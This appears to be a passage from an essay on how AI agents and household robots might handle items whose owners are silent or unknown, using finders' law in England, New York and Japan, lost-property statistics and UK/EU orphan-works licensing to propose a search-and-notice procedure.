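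The agent's user also has much control over how likely Tom is to respond in time. He can have the agent send the notice the evening before a holiday, with a short deadline and a dull subject line, and he gains if Tom misses it. If every colleague's agent is allowed to do this, Tom has to read all his notices just to keep what he already has.

English courts have been reluctant to let one person impose the burden of replying on another. In *Felthouse v. Bindley* (1862), an uncle wrote to his nephew that if he heard no more, he would consider the nephew's horse his for £30 15s. The nephew wanted to sell but didn't reply, and the court held that the uncle had not bought the horse. In *Sachs v. Miklos* (1948), a man was storing an acquaintance's furniture and wanted the room back. When his letters went unanswered, he sold the furniture. The court held that he had no right to sell it because there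 was no emergency.

An owner's silence counts for more when the owner has agreed in advance what it will mean. If Tom has told his colleagues to delete his drafts whenever he doesn't object within a week, a week of silence meets the condition he set for permission. Past dealings can sometimes establish a similar rule, but an agent that inferred one from two unanswered messages would be assuming that Tom agreed to the rule as well as to the deletion.

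When the parties have no agreement, the law can provide a procedure. In England and Wales, an owner who wants to do certain work on a wall shared with a neighbour must give her notice. If she doesn't consent within 14 days, the law treats her as having refused. Surveyors then settle the matter, so her silence doesn't block the work indefinitely. If she ignores a request to appoint a surveyor, the other owner can appoint one on her behalf. An office could do something similar for its shared drive by having a colleague with no stake in the outcome review the files of people who don't reply.

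Parliament also changed the law for people like the man with the furniture. Since 1977, someone left holding uncollected goods has been able to sell them after giving proper notice or making reasonable attempts to trace the owner. The seller must give the owner the proceeds, minus the costs of the sale and anything owed for storage or other work. This is a fair compromise for a wardrobe, but it wouldn't help the daughter, because nobody else would buy her drawing.

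## When nobody knows who the owner is

Suppose the family gives a party for thirty people, and the next morning the robot finds an umbrella by the kitchen table that nobody in the house recognises. This is harder than waiting for Tom to reply, because Tom's colleagues know his habits, and he has an inbox and a deputy. The umbrella's owner may have strong views about people touching her things, but the robot doesn't know who she is, so it can only guess what umbrella owners usually want. It also can't send her a notice, and a system like COIN, which picks owners from a fixed list, could not even record that she exists. She may also have left the umbrella behind on purpose because she no longer wanted it.

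### One umbrella, several categories

Common-law courts traditionally classify a found thing by how its owner parted with it. It is *lost* if she dropped it without noticing, *mislaid* if she put it down deliberately and forgot it, and *abandoned* if she gave it up for good. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel, and an English court held that he had a better right to it than anyone except its true owner. A mislaid thing usually stays with whoever controls the premises, because the owner may come back for it. In *McAvoy v. Medina* (1866), a customer found a pocketbook on a table in a barber's shop, and a Massachusetts court decided that the barber should keep it for the owner.

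Small changes in what the guest did would move the umbrella from one category to another.

| What happened | Category | Who has the best claim |
|---|---|---|
| It slipped off her bag on the street outside | Lost | The guest, then the finder |
| She leaned it against the table and forgot it | Mislaid | The guest, then the household |
| It broke, and she left it behind because she no longer wanted it | Abandoned | Whoever takes it |
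| She gave it to the robot to look after | Entrusted | The guest |
| She borrowed it from a stand that her block of flats keeps for residents | Shared | The residents, under the building's rules |

Any umbrella once had an owner, but other things on the table may not have. A shell from the beach probably belonged to nobody until the daughter picked it up.

The robot may see the same umbrella in several of these cases, because the category depends on what the owner noticed and intended, and the robot can't find her to ask. Judges have the same difficulty. In *Benjamin v. Lindner Aviation* (1995), a mechanic found about $18,000 hidden in the wing of an aeroplane. Most of the Iowa Supreme Court thought someone had mislaid the money, which gave the bank that owned the plane the better claim. The dissenting judges thought someone had abandoned it, which would have given it to the mechanic.

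When the robot can't tell, it should assume the umbrella is lost or mislaid. If that is wrong, an unwanted umbrella is stored for a while. If the robot wrongly assumes the umbrella is abandoned, the owner may never get it back. New York's lost-property statute similarly covers mislaid things as well as lost ones, and presumes that other finds are lost unless someone proves otherwise in court.

### Finders' duties in New York and Japan

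Japan imposes a stronger duty to hand in lost property. *Losers* (West, 2003) compares Japan's system with New York's. Japan has since replaced the law West studied, and Nagasaki Prefectural Police's guide for businesses, *遺失物取扱いのしおり* (2026), sets out the current Lost Property Act.

| | New York | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Finds covered | Those worth $20 or more | Those of any value |
| What the finder must do | Return the thing or take it to the police within ten days | Promptly return it or take it to the police, or give it to the staff if it was in a staffed building or vehicle |
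| How long the owner has | Three months if it is worth less than $100, longer if it is worth more | Three months |
| Who gets it if no owner appears | The finder | Usually the finder, otherwise the business that handed it in or the local government |

Japan also gives finders reasons to act quickly. An owner who gets her property back must pay the finder between 5 and 20 percent of its value. If it was found in a shop or on a train, the finder and the business each get half that rate. Keeping a lost item can be a crime, and a finder who hands it in late loses the reward and any chance of owning it. The deadline is 24 hours for giving it to staff in a shop or on a train, and a week for taking something found on the street to the police.

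A finder can never become the owner of some things, such as driving licences, diaries, phones and customer lists, because they contain personal information. The police destroy them if no owner appears. A robot should be equally careful with a found notebook. The first page might show whose it is, but the robot has no good reason to read the rest.

West deliberately dropped 100 phones and 20 wallets in Tokyo and the same number in Midtown Manhattan. Finders returned 95 phones and 17 wallets in Tokyo, and 77 phones and 8 wallets in Manhattan, where two of the returned wallets were empty. They took most of the Tokyo items to the police, but only a few of the New York ones. Outside a New York grocery whose customers were mostly Japanese, West got back 84 phones and 12 wallets. He argues that simple rules, rewards and neighbourhood police boxes, and not just honesty, explain much of Japan's success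 in returning lost property. The grocery result fits that view because its customers returned less than people in Tokyo did, but Japanese people who move to New York may differ from those who stay in Japan.

Tokyo publishes detailed figures on lost property. The cash and phone rates below come from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Lost & Found Property System*. The rate for all items combines that source's count of returns with the number of items handed in, which comes from Nippon.com's *Finders Hand in Record ¥4.5 Billion in Lost Cash to Tokyo Police*. The umbrella rate uses numbers from Free Malaysia Today's *Tokyo police care for lost umbrellas, keys, dogs and cats* (2024).

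| Handed in to Tokyo police | Share returned to owners |
|---|---|
| Phones, 2025 | 83% |
| Cash, 2025 | 72% |
| All items, 2025 | 27% |
| Umbrellas, 2023 | 1% |

These are shares of what finders handed in, not of what people lost. Owners reported about 225,000 phones missing in 2025 and got back about 120,000. When West asked New York's police for return figures, they said they had none, so a comparison isn't possible.

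A phone is easy to trace, and its owner badly wants it back. One black umbrella looks much like another, and buying a new one may be less trouble than going to the police. The 1 percent figure suggests that most owners make little effort to recover their umbrellas, so a robot that spent a week looking for an umbrella's owner would probably be wasting its time. The figure doesn't show that the other 99 percent of owners abandoned their umbrellas when they left them on the train.

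### Orphan works

Copyright law has the most developed procedure for getting permission from an unknown owner. An *orphan work* is a copyrighted work, such as a photograph or book, whose right holder nobody can identify or find. An archive may own a box of old letters, but the writers or their heirs usually hold the copyright, so the archive may need their permission to put the letters online.

Under an EU directive of 2012, libraries, museums, archives and some other public institutions can use many orphan works without a licence, as CopyrightUser's *Orphan Works* explains. The procedure has four steps:

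1. *Search.* Before using a work, the institution makes a *diligent search*, a good-faith check of the sources suited to that kind of work. For a book, these include library catalogues and publishers' associations. It normally searches in the country where the work first appeared.
2. *Record.* It keeps a record of the search and registers the work in a public EU database.
3. *Use.* It may then copy the work and put it online for its public mission. Other EU countries accept that the work is an orphan.
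4. *Compensate.* If the right holder appears, she can end the work's orphan status and claim fair compensation.

The United Kingdom added a licensing scheme in 2014 that is open to anyone and covers commercial uses. According to the Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright*, the applicant must make a diligent search and pay £20 to apply for one work, or £80 for 30. The office, a government agency, checks the search and can refuse the application. If it approves, the applicant pays a licence fee and may use the work in the UK for up to seven years. A right holder who appears within eight years can claim the fee, but the licence still runs until it expires, according to the Northern Irish business guide *Copyright*.

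A public office gives permission in the right holder's place, using authority from Parliament, so nobody has to presume that she would have consented. A household robot has no such office to turn to.

Few people have used the scheme. By April 2019 the office had licensed 828 works, fewer than the government had expected, and collected £21,571.77 in fees, or about £26 per work, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *Management of copyright (Orphan Works and Extended Collective licensing)* (2020). Canada's older scheme granted only 260 licences between 1990 and 2012, as Kretschmer notes in *What price “expropriation”?*. British institutions used the EU exception more, registering 11,368 works in its first five years, although about 94 percent were parts of larger works, such as magazine articles.

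Britain lost the exception at the end of 2020, when its transition out of the EU ended, so its institutions now have to rely on licences or other exceptions. The EU directive remains in force. In 2019 the EU added a separate procedure for works that are no longer on sale.

### When the search costs more than the use is worth

Critics of orphan-works schemes object mainly to the cost of searching. CREATe (2014), a copyright research centre, cited a government estimate that one search takes 3.5 to 6 hours and costs £44.60 to £76.50. A full-time archivist could therefore trace 250 to 440 right holders a year, and would need 23 to 40 years to trace those for 10,000 letters, each by a different person. The estimate may also be too low. The British Film Institute told the government that the British Library's searches cost well over £28.60 an hour, so even a 3.5-hour search would cost more than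 £100.

About 84 percent of the UK licences were for non-commercial use, for which the fee is 10 pence per work, according to CopyrightUser. An archive can therefore spend £45 searching for a right holder who would receive 10 pence. Stobo, Patterson and colleagues studied rights clearance for one collection, made up largely of fragments of other works. They concluded that the licence and the EU exception could both suit a few high-risk works, but neither suited mass digitisation.

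The UK Government (2014) anticipated this objection, saying that searches are voluntary and that institutions will make them only when they think the use is worth the effort. This protects the archive's budget, but it leaves most of the letters in the box. It also tempts people to use material without searching. In the 2020 review, about 27 percent of the universities that responded said they still used copyright material based on their own assessment of the risk.

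The better defence of requiring a search is that it sometimes succeeds. The Intellectual Property Office reports that applicants found some right holders this way and could then ask them for permission. Without a required search, a publisher could treat any photographer who might refuse as missing. Artists' representatives complained that this already happens, and that the office had licensed works whose right holders were easy to find. BAPLA, a picture-library association, had received only 58 enquiries about still images, although the office had licensed 652. That gap is large, even though one enquiry may cover several images and some searches may not need BAPLA's help.

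The Intellectual Property Office reported that no right holder had come forward about a licensed work in the first five years. Its *Orphan works licenses in the UK* (2020) reports that people had made 20 claims through the office's register by August 2020, and that the office had compensated none of them. That could mean that the searches were good, but a photographer can't claim if she never hears about the licence, and 10 pence gives her little reason to.

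Critics seem to be right about the box of letters, while defenders seem to be right about a photograph on the cover of a bestseller. The EU's 2019 procedure allows for this difference by replacing the search for each owner with a public notice. An organisation that represents many right holders can license works that are no longer on sale to libraries and museums for non-commercial use, even when the right holders are not members. The works must be listed on a public website for six months beforehand, and any right holder can opt out.

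Software agents could make searching much less work, since an agent can check fifty catalogues in a few minutes. But people still have to answer the enquiries. In a BAPLA survey, 38 percent of the members who responded had spent more than £1,000 on processing search requests. If searching takes almost no effort, these members could receive thousands more requests.

### A procedure for agents

An agent that finds something and can't identify its owner could follow six steps drawn from the two kinds of law. The procedure as a whole is a proposal, and the evidence for its parts comes from human finders and institutions, not from tests of robots.

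| Step | For the umbrella | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Search in proportion to value | Message the party's group chat | Proposal; the orphan-works schemes choose sources by the type of work |
| Post a notice | Leave a card by the front door | Legal practice; Tokyo's figures show that owners do claim things, but don't isolate the effect of notices |
| Preserve the thing | Dry it and put it in a cupboard | Legal duty in Japan; no measured effect |
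| Keep a record | Note where and when it turned up | Legal practice, with a few reported successes |
| Prefer reversible handling | Store it instead of giving it away | Proposal |
| Return it or compensate | Give it back, or pay for it if it is gone | Legal practice; little evidence about compensation |

The robot should keep searching as long as the next step would save the owner more, on average, than it costs. Suppose the umbrella is worth £15 to her. A message to the group chat takes up £2 worth of people's time and has a 60 percent chance of reaching her, so it saves her £9 on average. If nobody answers, going through the doorbell video might take £5 worth of time and identify her one time in five. That would save her only £3 on average, so the robot should stop. For a £2,000 ring, the same video would be worth £400. Similarly, under English criminal law, keeping a found item isn't theft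 if the finder genuinely believes that reasonable steps would not reveal the owner.

A notice should say enough for the owner to recognise her property, but not so much that anyone could claim it. The card could mention an umbrella and the date but leave out the duck-shaped handle, since whoever describes the handle is probably the owner. The online shop used the same method when it released an account only to a customer who could give the right street.

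Records help when an owner starts looking later. Tokyo's lost-property centre once received a pair of children's glasses and matched them to a foreign traveller's report by the place and time they were found. The centre sent the glasses to the family, who had already gone home. This is only one story, from the city's own website, but it shows why it is useful to record when and where something was found, such as "Friday, under the kitchen table".

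Software agents find ownerless things too, such as a folder on the shared drive whose creator has left the company. System administrators sometimes run a *scream test*, in which they switch something off without deleting it and wait to see who complains. The test is reversible, and it alerts people who would never read an announcement. But it can miss things people seldom use. If the agent archives a folder in March and deletes it in June, an accountant who needs it in December will find out too late.

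The procedure also needs a rule for unclaimed items. Japan can safely let finders keep most unclaimed items because the police hold them and publish the notices. But if the user's robot searches for the owner and the user keeps whatever nobody claims, the user gains from a bad search. A designer could avoid this by having the robot hand valuable items to the police or a building manager and give cheap ones to charity after the waiting period.

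Selling is sometimes reasonable before then. Under Japan's Act, the police and some large businesses can sell umbrellas, clothes and bicycles two weeks after publishing a notice. They hold the money, minus the cost of the sale, for the owner. Selling works for an ordinary umbrella, but not for one that belonged to the guest's grandfather, and a robot can't tell the two apart by looking.

### When legal systems disagree about the thing

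A designer can give the robot the local deadlines. The Research Foundation for Safe Society's *各国遺失物法令等比較表* (2012) listed holding periods for lost property of four weeks in London, 60 days in Quebec, six months in Germany and up to three years in New York. Some of these may have changed. A robot that didn't know the local period could keep everything for three years.

Waiting longer doesn't help if countries classify the same thing differently. Suppose a gardening robot digs up a dozen silver coins from the 1600s. In England they would normally count as treasure, which the finder must report to a coroner within 14 days and the Crown can claim. If the robot kept the coins for three years as a precaution, it would make its user break the law. In Japan the coins would be buried property, and the owner would have six months to appear.

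A broken umbrella in a rubbish bin can look abandoned and still belong to someone. In *Williams v. Phillips* (1957), an English court upheld the convictions of dustmen who had taken things from the rubbish they collected, because householders leave rubbish for the council, not for anyone who wants it.

An orphan work can fall under several legal systems at once. A museum with a UK licence for an old photograph may use it only in the UK, but people everywhere can see its website. The United States has no comparable licensing scheme, so the museum's agent would have no office to ask for permission there.

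Never picking things up might not solve the robot's problem. West notes that Japanese law doesn't punish people who walk past lost property, and common-law countries generally don't either. But under the current Japanese Act, a person becomes the finder of something another person has left behind as soon as they discover it. Read literally, this could give the robot's user duties once the robot has seen the umbrella. Jewish law, as West describes it, goes further and requires a Jew who sees something that another Jew has lost in a public place to stop, pick it up and look after it until the owner gets it back. If the robot belongs to someone who follows that rule, leaving the umbrella on the pavement could be the wrong choice.
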